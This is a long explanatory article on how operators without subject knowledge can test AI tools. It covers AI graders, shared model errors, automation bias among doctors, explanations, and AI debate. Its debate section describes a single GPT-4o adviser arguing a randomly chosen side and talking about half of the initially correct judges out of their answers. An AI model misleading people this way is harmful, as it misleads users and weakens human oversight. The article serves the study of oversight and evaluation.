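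These graders are about two years old, and newer models get fewer questions wrong, but an operator most needs help with the questions that newer models still get wrong. More recent work finds the same weakness. Kranti and Vajjala (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer*, tested graders in three languages and found that they tended to credit wrong answers when they had no reference answer. Adding one reversed up to 85% of the verdicts in some settings, and the changes generally matched human marks. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) tested 12 graders without reference answers and found that their scores changed from run to run and clustered near the top of the scale.

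Marking is easy when a question has a single short answer and the grader is given that answer. *KCSAT-ML* (2026) compared GPT-5's verdicts with those of a simple matching program on 70,431 answers to exam questions with whole-number solutions. The two agreed 99.3% of the time.

### What else the grader needs

A reference answer can make grading worse when many answers are acceptable. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, had graders look for errors in news summaries. Supplying the original article increased the share of their complaints that pointed to real errors. Adding a correct reference summary next to the article removed 82% of that gain. A letter also has many good translations, so the city official would probably do better to supply the English original and her list of unacceptable errors than a single reference translation.

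Giving the grader the material the tool worked from matters more than which grader is used. In one example from Kumar and colleagues, a user asked what it costs on average to add a second floor to a house. The AI assistant retrieved three passages and replied that they did not allow an estimate, although one of them gave a price range. A grader that received only the reply missed the error in all three attempts, but flagged it when it also received the passages. On a larger collection of such cases, three graders scored at most 0.59 without the source and at least 0.78 with it, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5. The most expensive grader cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest, but paying more did not make up for a missing source.

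An operator with good reference answers may not need an AI grader for a small test. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), two of the researchers marked GPT-4o's answers to legal questions, using the official answers and the relevant legal documents. Their marks agreed closely (kappa = 0.88). The researchers report that this material made reliable marking feasible even without specialised legal expertise.

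The AI grader in the same study agreed with the human marks in 88.3% of cases. But people accepted 72% of the answers, so a grader that accepted everything would have agreed with them 72% of the time. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026), which evaluated 21 graders from nine providers, criticises the common practice of reporting raw agreement for this reason.

The grader was also stricter than the people and accepted only 62% of the answers. An operator who knows how a grader errs can correct for it:

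true share of good answers = (share the grader accepts − f) / (t − f)

Here t is the share of good answers that the grader accepts, and f is the share of bad answers it accepts. In *Beyond Case Law*, t was 85% and f was about 3%. If the same grader accepted 70% of a new batch of similar answers, about 82% of the batch would probably be good. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) uses the same two rates in its estimates and allows them to differ between kinds of answers. But to learn the two rates, the operator needs people who can mark a sample of answers correctly.

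### Estimating accuracy from agreement alone

In some circumstances, it is possible to work out how accurate several systems are without knowing any right answers. Suppose three systems answer the same yes-or-no questions. They make their errors independently, and each is equally accurate whether the right answer is yes or no. Call their accuracies a, b and c. The earlier formula for agreement between a tool and its reference answers also applies to the first two systems:

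agreement = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)

Doubling this and subtracting 1 gives a simple product:

2 × agreement − 1 = (2a − 1)(2b − 1)

Each factor is 0 for a system that guesses and 1 for a perfect one. Write x, y and z for the three factors 2a − 1, 2b − 1 and 2c − 1. If the pairs agree in 74%, 66% and 62% of cases, then:

- xy = 2 × 0.74 − 1 = 0.48
- xz = 2 × 0.66 − 1 = 0.32
- yz = 2 × 0.62 − 1 = 0.24

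Multiplying xy by xz and dividing by yz gives x² = 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64. So x is 0.8, y is 0.48 / 0.8 = 0.6, and z is 0.32 / 0.8 = 0.4. The accuracies are therefore 90%, 80% and 70%. Accuracies of 10%, 20% and 30% would produce the same agreements, so the tester also has to assume that the systems are better than chance.

The statisticians A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene published the general method in 1979. It allows more than two possible answers and a separate error rate for each. A computer can start by treating the majority vote as correct and calculating each system's error rates against it. The computer then recalculates the most probable answers, giving more weight to the systems that seem more accurate, and repeats both steps until the results stop changing.

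The simple version doesn't work well for the X-ray clinic, because nodules are rare and tools usually have different error rates for healthy and diseased patients. Three tools that never flag anything would all appear 100% accurate. Small samples also make the estimates imprecise. If the 62% agreement came out as 59%, which could easily happen with 200 cases, the estimate for the best system would rise from 90% to 96%.

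Shared errors do more damage, because the formula treats all agreement beyond chance as a sign of accuracy. Suppose that all three systems give the same wrong answer in a tenth of all cases, perhaps because their developers used similar training data. In the other cases, they behave as before. The pairs now agree in about 77%, 69% and 66% of cases, and the estimates are far too high:

| | System A | System B | System C |
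|---|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 81% | 72% | 63% |
| Accuracy estimated from agreement | 90% | 83% | 74% |

Testing more cases would not help, and an operator can't detect the problem from the three agreement figures. For example, three copies of the same tool would always agree, so each would appear perfect.

### How often models make the same mistakes

Language models share many errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of 71 models to 14,042 four-option multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong options. In a second collection with 349 models, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice. Some of this overlap may come from tempting options or mistakes in the answer key. But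 models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

Kim and colleagues also simulated graders that marked an answer as correct if it matched their own. These graders overrated models less accurate than themselves because they accepted the errors they shared with those models. They underrated more accurate models because they rejected correct answers to questions they had gotten wrong.

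Panels suffer from the same problem. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven developers 1,000 pairs of sentences. For each pair, they had to decide whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. A hundred people had already labelled every pair, and Kohli treated the majority's choice as correct. He then used a formula from survey statistics to estimate how many independent votes the panel was worth:

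effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

In this formula, k is the number of graders and φ is the average correlation between two graders' errors. Nine graders with a correlation of 0.391 are equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. At this correlation, even an unlimited number of graders would be equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes.

All nine graders agreed on 319 of the pairs, and 9.1% of these unanimous verdicts were wrong. If the errors had been independent, the figure would have been about 0.02%. The panel's majority vote was right in 72.0% of cases, compared with 71.8% for the best single grader and 70.7% for the method of Dawid and Skene. On two similar datasets, the best single grader beat the panel by 2.5 and 6.5 percentage points, but a tester needs known correct answers to find out which grader is best.

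Many of Kohli's sentence pairs are ambiguous, so some of the "errors" may be defensible readings that the models share. But on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of the people agreed, the panel was still worth only 2.67 votes. Choosing graders from different companies helped little. The two graders with the most similar errors were Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) also found overlapping errors among AI graders. It examined 92 errors made on a benchmark of medical conversations by a "decision model", a cheaper alternative to a language model as grader. Three language models repeated the decision model's wrong verdict 55.8% of the time, about twice the 27.5% expected if errors were independent. Their combined verdict did not beat the best single grader on any dataset in the study.

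*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 yes-or-no questions about future events and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. These correlations are weaker evidence of a shared flaw, because a surprising event makes every sensible forecaster wrong.

An operator can still use disagreement between graders to find answers worth checking. In Kohli's main test, the panel was right in 91% of unanimous cases but only 63% of the rest. If the official can pay a Spanish speaker to check only some of her letters, she should include those the graders split on, mixed with a few they agreed on.

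### Graders that agree with each other but not with people

When human experts disagree about an answer, a panel of AI graders can still agree, which hides the dispute. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) describes an answer from the Thai bar exam that omitted the decisive legal provision. One examiner gave it minimal credit because of the omission, while another accepted the reasoning because the provision was implicit. All three AI graders classified the answer as correct with acceptable reasoning. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025) reports that automatic marks on a Polish legal exam differed substantially from those of the official examiners.

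One possible remedy is to rewrite more clearly the parts of the scoring guide that graders interpret differently. An operator without subject knowledge could do this because it requires no human marks. In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim (2026) tested the idea with five graders (three Claude models, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite) on three collections of texts that people had already rated: news summaries, medical conversations and everyday chat.

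Han and Kim had a language model split each scoring guide into clauses. The five graders applied every clause to a sample of texts, which showed where they disagreed most. The language model then rewrote 23 of the most disputed clauses, often adding examples of texts that passed and failed. For comparison, it also edited 23 other clauses in the same way. The graders then marked the remaining texts with each version of the guide. The experiment took 129,770 requests, and the marking cost about $237.

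| Texts | Agreement among graders, before and after | Agreement with people, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| News summaries | 0.577 → 0.646 | 0.501 → 0.494 |
| Medical conversations | 0.375 → 0.362 | 0.681 → 0.659 |
| Everyday chat | 0.659 → 0.685 | 0.730 → 0.735 |

Each row uses a different statistic for agreement with people, so those figures can be compared only within a row. The rise in agreement among graders on news summaries was the only change that met the criteria Han and Kim had set in advance. The comparison edits, which changed the other clauses, did not produce this rise, so it came from targeting the disputed ones. But the study did not detect any improvement in the graders' agreement with the human experts. On all three collections, the graders matched people slightly less well after the targeted edits than after the comparison edits, though chance could explain the difference.

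The likely reason is that disagreement among graders shows that a clause is unclear but not what it was meant to require. Suppose the official's guide requires a translation to sound "natural", and the graders disagree about whether a city letter should use the formal or the familiar word for "you". A new clause requiring the familiar form would end the disagreement, even if the city's Spanish-speaking residents expect the formal one. Han and Kim suggest using disagreement to find unclear clauses, and then a small set of human marks or the original instructions to decide how to reword them.

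Despite the study's results, clearer clauses may sometimes help. On the medical conversations, the edits affected only 15% of the items. The language model that rewrote the clauses was also a Claude model, like three of the graders, so it may have favoured wordings that suited those graders.

Han and Kim also found an error that any operator could look for. A reply met one medical criterion only if it asked the user no follow-up questions. In a trial run, the graders received an invented reply made up entirely of such questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly explained that the reply failed, then recorded a pass. GPT-6 Luna also recorded a pass, without an explanation. An operator can write a few obviously good and obviously bad answers and check how a grader marks them before trusting it with real answers. Rewording criteria that contain a "not" may also help.

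### Calibrating graders on expert decisions

A more expensive approach is to adjust the grader until it reproduces experts' decisions. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026) describes how the organisation Forum AI does this. Senior experts first explain how they judge particular AI answers, and staff turn their reasoning into a written standard. Other experts then use the standard to label a set of examples. Developers revise the grader until its labels match the experts' as closely as possible, then test it on examples they held back.

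Goldfarb and colleagues tried this on AI answers about the news. One grader judged the sources that an answer cited, and another judged whether an answer was politically neutral. Two experts labelled every example, and a senior expert settled their disagreements:

| Grader's task | Examples for adjusting the grader | Examples held back for the test | Labels from the two experts |
|---|---|---|---|
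| Judge the sources | About 230 | About 150 | About 760 |
| Judge neutrality | About 100 | About 160 | About 520 |

These numbers do not include the interviews, which took several hundred hours across all of Forum AI's subjects. A simpler task might need fewer labels than this one organisation used, but an operator can't make the final test much smaller. Even with 150 examples, a grader that matches the experts on 135 has a 95% confidence interval for agreement of about 84% to 94%.

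The calibrated grader agreed closely with the experts on which sources were bad, with a kappa of 0.79. For comparison, the researchers had two AI coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, write their own scoring guides from a short task description and some unlabeled examples. The agents' graders reached only 0.03 and 0.30.

This comparison probably exaggerates the benefit of calibration, because the experts' standard defined what counted as a bad source and the two agents had to guess that definition. The study also didn't test a grader that had the written standard but hadn't been adjusted on labelled examples, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the labels. An operator might get much of the benefit by giving a grader an expert's written criteria. Even the calibrated grader's average source scores for whole answers had a correlation of only 0.37 with the experts' scores.

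Expert labels can also correct a grader's result. After the grader marks thousands of answers, an expert marks a random sample of them, and the tester uses the differences to adjust the overall score. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2025) proves that if the grader is no more accurate than the tool it marks, no such correction can reduce the number of expert labels needed by more than half. An operator who would need 400 expert-marked answers to measure a tool's accuracy with a certain precision would therefore still need at least 200. The limit does not apply if the grader is more accurate than the tool, as it may well be when it receives reference answers that an expert has checked.

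## Whether an operator can catch errors one answer at a time

The methods described so far estimate how often a tool is wrong. Many organisations rely instead on a person who checks each answer before anyone acts on it. The X-ray clinic could have an assistant check every image the tool marks, and the city official could read every letter before it goes out. These checks protect people only if the reviewer can tell a wrong answer from a right one.

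The reviewer also has to see the cases the tool got wrong. To catch the nodules the tool missed, the assistant would have to read the archived images too, which is the work the clinic bought the tool to do.

### How to measure a reviewer

A reviewer can go wrong by accepting a wrong answer (overreliance) or by rejecting a right one (underreliance). Appropriate reliance means doing neither:

| | User accepts the answer | User rejects the answer |
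|---|---|---|
| Tool is right | Appropriate reliance | Underreliance |
| Tool is wrong | Overreliance | Appropriate reliance |

Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments that measured this. Eight of them also reported agreement, the share of the tool's answers that users accepted. Agreement is easy to count because it requires no reference answers, but it says very little about a reviewer. Suppose three people each review the same 100 answers, of which 90 are right:

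| Reviewer | Agreement with the tool | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 100% | 10 | 0 |
| Rejects only the ten wrong answers | 90% | 0 | 0 |
| Rejects only ten of the right answers | 90% | 10 | 10 |

The best and worst of these reviewers have the same agreement rate. The accuracy of the final decisions, which 16 of the experiments reported, is more informative but can still mislead, because the person who accepts every answer gets 90% accuracy without checking anything.

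In 20 of the 22 experiments, participants first decided alone, then saw the tool's answer and could change their own. If the two answers already matched, the final decision reveals little about the participant's judgement. Ten of the experiments therefore measured how often participants who disagreed with the tool switched from a wrong answer to the tool's correct one, and how often they kept a correct answer when the tool was wrong. These measures suit a radiologist better than a clinic manager, whose first opinion about an X-ray would be close to a guess.

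Whichever measure a tester uses, somebody has to know which answers are wrong. Researchers often plant known errors, and an operator can do the same. If a radiologist supplies 20 images that the tool got wrong, the operator can mix them into an assistant's normal work and count how many the assistant catches. A test with only 20 images gives a rough estimate. If the assistant catches 12, the 95% confidence interval for the catch rate is about 36% to 81%.

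### Doctors with and without specialist training

Experiments on doctors show how much subject knowledge helps a reviewer. *Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021) tested 138 radiologists and 127 doctors of internal or emergency medicine, who often look at chest X-rays but have less training in reading them. Each doctor saw eight X-rays with suggested diagnoses, two of which were wrong. Human experts had written all the suggestions, but the researchers told some doctors that an AI system had written them.

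Among the doctors without radiology training, 42% misdiagnosed both cases that came with wrong advice, and 17% got both right. For radiologists, both figures were 28%. Two such cases per person are too few to show which doctors are reliably careful, since someone who follows wrong advice half the time would get both wrong a quarter of the time. The experiment also had no group that worked without advice, so some of the doctors might have made the same errors anyway.

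Radiologists rated the advice lower when they believed it came from an AI system. But their diagnoses were no more accurate, so their scepticism did not help them reject the wrong suggestions. An operator who asks reviewers whether they trust the tool will therefore learn little about how they use it.

Even specialists can miss errors when they check answers one at a time. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. A supposed AI system suggested a category for each image. Its suggestions were right for the first ten mammograms, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust it, and wrong for 12 of the next 40.

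| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Extensive | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The suggestions for those 40 mammograms were right 70% of the time. The percentages in the table imply that the least experienced readers rated about 62% of the mammograms correctly and the most experienced about 71%. The inexperienced radiologists' ratings therefore contained more errors than the suggestions did, and the very experienced radiologists' ratings contained only slightly fewer. These figures may not apply to a real tool. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that the system was simulated and that real tools may make fewer or different errors.

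Two further experiments found better results for experts. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* had nine readers examine 20 brain scans with and without AI marks, a comparison that the chest X-ray study lacked. On some scans, the AI marked harmless features that resemble an aneurysm, a bulge in an artery. Inexperienced readers rated these scans as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings when they worked alone, but in only seven of 30 when they saw the false marks. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both with and without the marks.

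Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, tested 20 radiology residents on 15 invented breast cases. Each case came with an AI estimate of the cancer risk, which was either about right or off by 33 to 80 percentage points. Residents early in their training chose the right next step, such as a biopsy, in 77.3% of cases with a good estimate and 45.3% of cases with a bad one. When the patient had cancer, their accuracy was 92% with a good estimate and 48% with a bad one. Advanced residents chose correctly in 90.7% of cases with a good estimate and 89.3% with a bad one.

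GPT-4 Turbo, now an old model, wrote these cases as text, and two radiologists checked them. The residents therefore read descriptions of the images and didn't have to interpret the images themselves. That may explain why the advanced residents resisted the bad estimates so well, while many radiologists in the mammogram experiment did not. Each group had only ten residents, so the result may also be partly due to chance.

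Even the least experienced readers in these experiments were doctors, so none tested anyone like the clinic's assistant. Someone with no medical training is unlikely to reject more wrong answers than a junior radiologist without also rejecting many right ones.

*The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) summarises earlier research in which experts tended to dismiss good advice and novices tended to follow bad advice. Experienced radiologists were more likely to ignore correct AI advice, especially if it contradicted their first diagnosis. An expert who reviews a very good tool's answers can therefore make them less accurate.

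### Doctors using language models

A language model can make a wrong diagnosis sound convincing, and doctors can still be misled after a short course. The trial *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* took place in Pakistan in mid-2025 with 44 doctors, all of whom had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult GPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three of the cases.

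Doctors given error-free recommendations averaged 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given the planted errors averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. Because the recommendations for the other three cases were sound, the loss on the flawed cases was probably about twice as large. Using the model was optional, and NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of participants consulted it.

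An older trial found that doctors relied too little on a language model. For *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Goh, Gallo and colleagues gave some doctors access to a model while others used only conventional resources. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that the 50 participants had median scores of 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. As in Bean and colleagues' experiment with the public, access to a good model was not enough to get good answers from it.

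Doctors in the 2025 trial saw prepared recommendations, while doctors in the older trial had to ask the model their own questions. The same profession can therefore rely too much on a model in one setting and too little in another, so an operator should measure how much staff rely on the tool in the routine they will actually follow.

### Explanations

Suppliers often add an explanation to each answer. An X-ray tool may colour the area that most influenced its result, and a chatbot may list its reasons. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that an explanation improves decisions only if it helps the user check the answer. They use the example of software that predicts whether a maze has a way out. Solving the maze takes a long time, but if the software draws the path, anyone can see whether it crosses a wall. This check can confirm that there is a way out, but a faulty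 path doesn't prove that there is none.

Fok and Weld list 29 experimental results and ask whether a person with AI advice and an explanation did better than either the person or the AI alone. In 21 cases, the combination did not. In three, it did, but people also did better when they saw only the AI's recommendation and confidence. The remaining five were clear successes, and in all five the explanation made the answer easier to check. Fok and Weld themselves decided which explanations counted as checkable, and the results were already public, so the pattern supports their theory less strongly than a new experiment would.

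A user needs to know enough about the task to check a tool's explanation. When a tool colours an area on an X-ray, a radiologist can check that area for a nodule, but a clinic assistant sees only a grey spot with colour around it. The assistant could notice if the tool had highlighted something outside the lung, which would be a good reason to call the radiologist. Most wrong answers are unlikely to be this obvious, because a tool can be wrong about a spot that looks plausible.

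In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (2023), Gaube, Suresh and colleagues tested marks of this kind on 222 doctors. The marks showed where on the X-ray the suggested condition was visible. They improved the accuracy of the doctors without radiology training by 5.7%. Radiologists improved by 3.4%, which could be due to chance. But every suggestion in this experiment was correct, so the result would have looked the same if the marks only made doctors more willing to accept any suggestion.

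Experiments that include wrong advice suggest that explanations may not help people catch errors. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), written explanations raised appropriate reliance, a combined score for accepting right advice and rejecting wrong advice, by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But participants overrode wrong advice in 40.0% of cases without explanations and 37.7% with them, which is no measurable improvement. The combined score can rise just because people accept more right answers, so an operator should ask for the share of wrong answers that reviewers rejected.

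*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), a review, describes a large experiment in which explanations from language models increased reliance on both correct and incorrect answers. Links to sources reduced overreliance, and so did visible contradictions within a wrong explanation. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found that reliance on the system tended to be higher among people who used the AI's explanations and lower among those who used the underlying evidence. These are correlations, and people who already distrusted the system may have been more inclined to look at the evidence.

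Explanations can help experts more. *LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy* reports an experiment in which 101 US radiologists each diagnosed 20 real cases from a brief description and at least one scan. Step-by-step reasoning from a language model improved their accuracy the most, while a list of possible diagnoses made them more likely to follow wrong advice. A radiologist can check each step against the scan, but the clinic's assistant could judge only whether the steps sound sensible.

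The official can check answers more easily when her chatbot answers questions about city rules and quotes the passage it used. She can find the passage in the document and see whether it supports the answer, because she already has the subject knowledge needed. For a tool that answers from written sources, an operator should insist on exact quotations with page numbers, which are more useful than a paragraph of reasons.

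### Confidence scores and second opinions

A confidence score is a tool's estimate of the chance that its answer is right. Reviewers could save time by checking only the answers with low scores, provided the scores are well calibrated, which means that about 90% of the answers with a score of 90% are right. If wrong answers got high scores, reviewers would skip them. An operator can't tell whether the scores are well calibrated without reference answers.

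Raees and Papangelis found no clear benefit even from showing people the AI's uncertainty, though they cite only one experiment on this. They report better results from second opinions and "cognitive forcing", which makes people think about a case before they accept the tool's answer. For instance, the clinic could require the radiologist to write down a diagnosis before seeing the tool's marks. This would do little for the assistant, who has no diagnosis to write down.

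In a trial reported in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) combined a confidence score with a second opinion. They gave 72 doctors with AI training six cases, each with a recommendation from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained planted errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a traffic light. The rating was the average of ratings from three language models of different families. This group's reasoning scores were 7.6 percentage points higher than those of the other doctors (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

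An operator can read a traffic light without subject knowledge, which makes this aid attractive. However, the researchers inserted the errors deliberately, so the three models had no particular reason to share them. Kim and Kohli's studies showed that language models often make the same mistakes, and a mistake that all three made would get a green light. The participants were also doctors, who could investigate a red light themselves, whereas the clinic's assistant would have to pass the case on to someone else.

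### Similar past cases

A tool can also show the reviewer examples of the class it assigned to an image. *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions* (Ford and Keane, 2025) tested this with 98 English speakers, using handwritten digits in Kannada, a script from southern India. After seeing examples of the digits, participants looked at 36 images that software had classified, half of them wrongly. Each image appeared next to three others from the class the software had chosen. If the software had mistaken a 6 for a 4, for example, the participant saw three 4s.

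One group saw the images that the software considered most similar to the one in question. For the other group, the researchers chose images that were more typical of the class. Participants rated how correct each classification was on a five-point scale:

| Examples shown | Average rating of correct classifications | Average rating of wrong classifications |
|---|---|---|
| Most similar to the image | 4.35 | 2.83 |
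| Most typical of the class | 4.33 | 2.49 |

The typical examples made errors easier to see without making people doubt correct classifications. Showing the most similar images can hide an error, because an untidy 6 that looks like a 4 will resemble the untidiest 4s in the collection.

This is one of the few aids that helped people with no subject knowledge. It worked because typical Kannada digits have clearly different shapes, which the participants could compare. But a nodule and a blood vessel seen end-on can both look like a small round spot, so three pictures of nodules might wrongly reassure the clinic's assistant. Raees and Papangelis also list three experiments in which examples did not improve appropriate reliance. Operators should test this method on cases with known answers before using it.

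### Two AI systems arguing opposite sides

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers, and a person decides which is right. The hope is that exposing a false claim is easier than defending one against a capable opponent, so a judge who couldn't find the flaw alone will recognise it when the opponent points it out.

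*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 121 claims about COVID-19 that experts had checked against scientific articles, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block fewer particles than surgical ones. The 68 judges were members of the public, half with mainstream views about the disease and half sceptical of those views. They first judged whether a claim was true, then either followed a debate between two copies of GPT-4o or talked to a single copy. Both formats had three rounds, and the judges could ask questions. The single copy argued for a randomly chosen side, so it was wrong about half the time.

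The judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after a debate but fell slightly, from 61.4% to 60.0%, after they heard one adviser. Judges with mainstream views changed a right answer to a wrong one in 8.6% of debates, compared with 22.9% of sessions with a single adviser. With 448 sessions of each kind, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

The results for the single adviser show how easily it could mislead people:

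| | Judges who were right at first | Judges who were wrong at first |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser argued for the right answer | 89.6% right afterwards | 74.7% right afterwards |
| Adviser argued for the wrong answer | 49.3% right afterwards | 18.9% right afterwards |

When the adviser was wrong, it persuaded about half of the initially correct judges to abandon their answer. Overall, judges were right in about 84% of sessions with a correct adviser and 37% of those with an incorrect one.

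The comparison is limited because an operator would not normally buy a tool that is wrong half the time. Going by these two figures, judges who reacted the same way to a better adviser would match the debate group's 70.1% once the adviser was right in about 70% of cases. With an adviser that was right 90% of the time, they would reach about 79%, but they would reach 90% by accepting everything it said. Debate therefore looks most useful for questions on which the operator has no reason to trust the tool's first answer.

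In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) found a similar effect with a newer model, Claude Opus 4.5, and different questions. Their debates were about little-known scientific and technological topics, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror images of natural molecules). Each side had three turns of up to 100 words. The researchers chose the judges so that about half started with a false belief about the topic.

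Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single adviser again made no significant difference (51.3% to 48.8%). But guessing between the two possible answers would give 50% accuracy. The percentages imply that about 92 people judged a debate, so the 95% confidence interval for their final accuracy runs from about 47% to 68%. The debates clearly corrected some false beliefs, but the judges may not have ended up much more accurate than if they had guessed.

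Combining several judges' answers by a vote that gave confident judges more weight raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting the judges discuss the case after the debate brought no further improvement. Across the debates and group discussions, judges with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100 were right 75% of the time, compared with 61.3% for all judges. An operator who acted only on verdicts this confident would have to settle more than 70% of the cases another way, and a quarter of the confident verdicts would still be wrong.

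Replacing the human judge with a weaker language model gave mixed results. After reading the debates, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance, and the small model Gemma 3 4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Even so, Claude Sonnet 4 did far better than the human judges. For questions like these, an operator may get a better answer by asking another model than by judging a debate themselves. This probably depends on the models having learned the relevant facts from public texts, and those texts don't include the contents of a patient's X-ray.

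Carro and colleagues summarise earlier experiments, which also had mixed results. Short debates did not help judges answer questions about a text they could not see in full. Debate did beat a single adviser when the debaters could read a text hidden from the judge, because they could quote the relevant passages. When debaters had no such advantage, judges given a debate did not consistently do better than judges who answered directly. A 2026 study found that debate helps only if the debaters are better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

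The clinic's assistant meets this last condition but would have trouble with the rest. If one AI system described a spot as having the sharp edge of a nodule and another labeled it a vessel, the assistant couldn't check either claim on the image. A debate about whether a letter gives the right deadline under city rules would suit the official much better, because she can look up the rule each side quotes.

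### Who took part in these experiments

Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used lay people or crowd workers, who do short online tasks for pay. In 45% of the experiments, the task was unrelated to what the participants knew. Seven used a simulated AI system. Raees and Papangelis conclude that such results may not represent real decisions, and the researchers who ran about half of the experiments acknowledge this problem.

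The results are therefore weak evidence about how radiologists or loan officers review AI answers at work. Lay participants are less of a drawback when the question is about operators without subject knowledge, who are lay people too. The tasks are a bigger concern, because many reliance experiments ask about things any adult knows something about, such as whether a review is positive or how much fat a meal contains. If people accept many wrong answers on such tasks, they will probably accept more when the AI is interpreting X-rays. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that users defer more to an AI system when its answers are harder to check.

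Differences in motivation could have the opposite effect. A crowd worker loses little by accepting a wrong answer, and participants in *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), which compared aids for checking AI answers, likewise had little personal stake in the quality of the data. The official, by contrast, may have to apologise to a resident who missed a hearing. But she also reads hundreds of letters, most of them correct, and nobody has told her that a third or a half contain errors, as was the case in several of the experiments. The percentages from these experiments are therefore poor forecasts for a particular office, which would have to plant its own errors to find out how many its staff catch.

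### Right answers accepted for poor reasons

The two-by-two table counts every accepted right answer as appropriate reliance. Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt (2026), in *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI*, object that this ignores why the person accepted it. The table counts a user who was swayed by a fluent, confident tone the same as one who examined the evidence, even though the first would have accepted a wrong answer just as readily. Karnatak and colleagues argue that a system deserves reliance only if it shows users the limits of its competence, lets them inspect and contest its answers, and gives weight to their own knowledge. Citations alone are not enough, because users must also be able to tell whether the source supports the claim.

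Fok and Weld make a different criticism of the table. Suppose two loan applications are identical and a tool predicts that both applicants will repay, but one of them defaults. According to the table, the bank was right to accept one prediction and wrong to accept the other, although nobody could have told the applications apart. Fok and Weld would instead call it appropriate to accept an answer if the tool is more likely to be right than the person. By this standard, a manager who accepts the X-ray tool's answers without understanding them may be acting sensibly.

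The two positions conflict less than they seem to. A test on the clinic's own cases can give a manager good grounds for relying on a tool, even without grounds specific to the image on the screen. Having an assistant glance at each answer doesn't strengthen those grounds. Karnatak and colleagues are right that a good average doesn't show when a particular case is unusual. But some unusual cases are easy to recognise without medical training. If the test included only adults and the next patient is nine, the assistant can see that from the date of birth and send the image straight to the radiologist.

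## Relying on suppliers, outside testers and experts

A manager who can't test a tool on the clinic's own cases has to rely on other people's tests. Suppose one company reports that its X-ray tool finds 94% of nodules, and a competitor replies that those nodules were easy to see and that its own tool does better on hard ones. Each company has a radiologist who supports its claim. The manager can't settle the dispute by looking at the images, so he or she has to decide whom to believe.

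### How a novice can choose between experts

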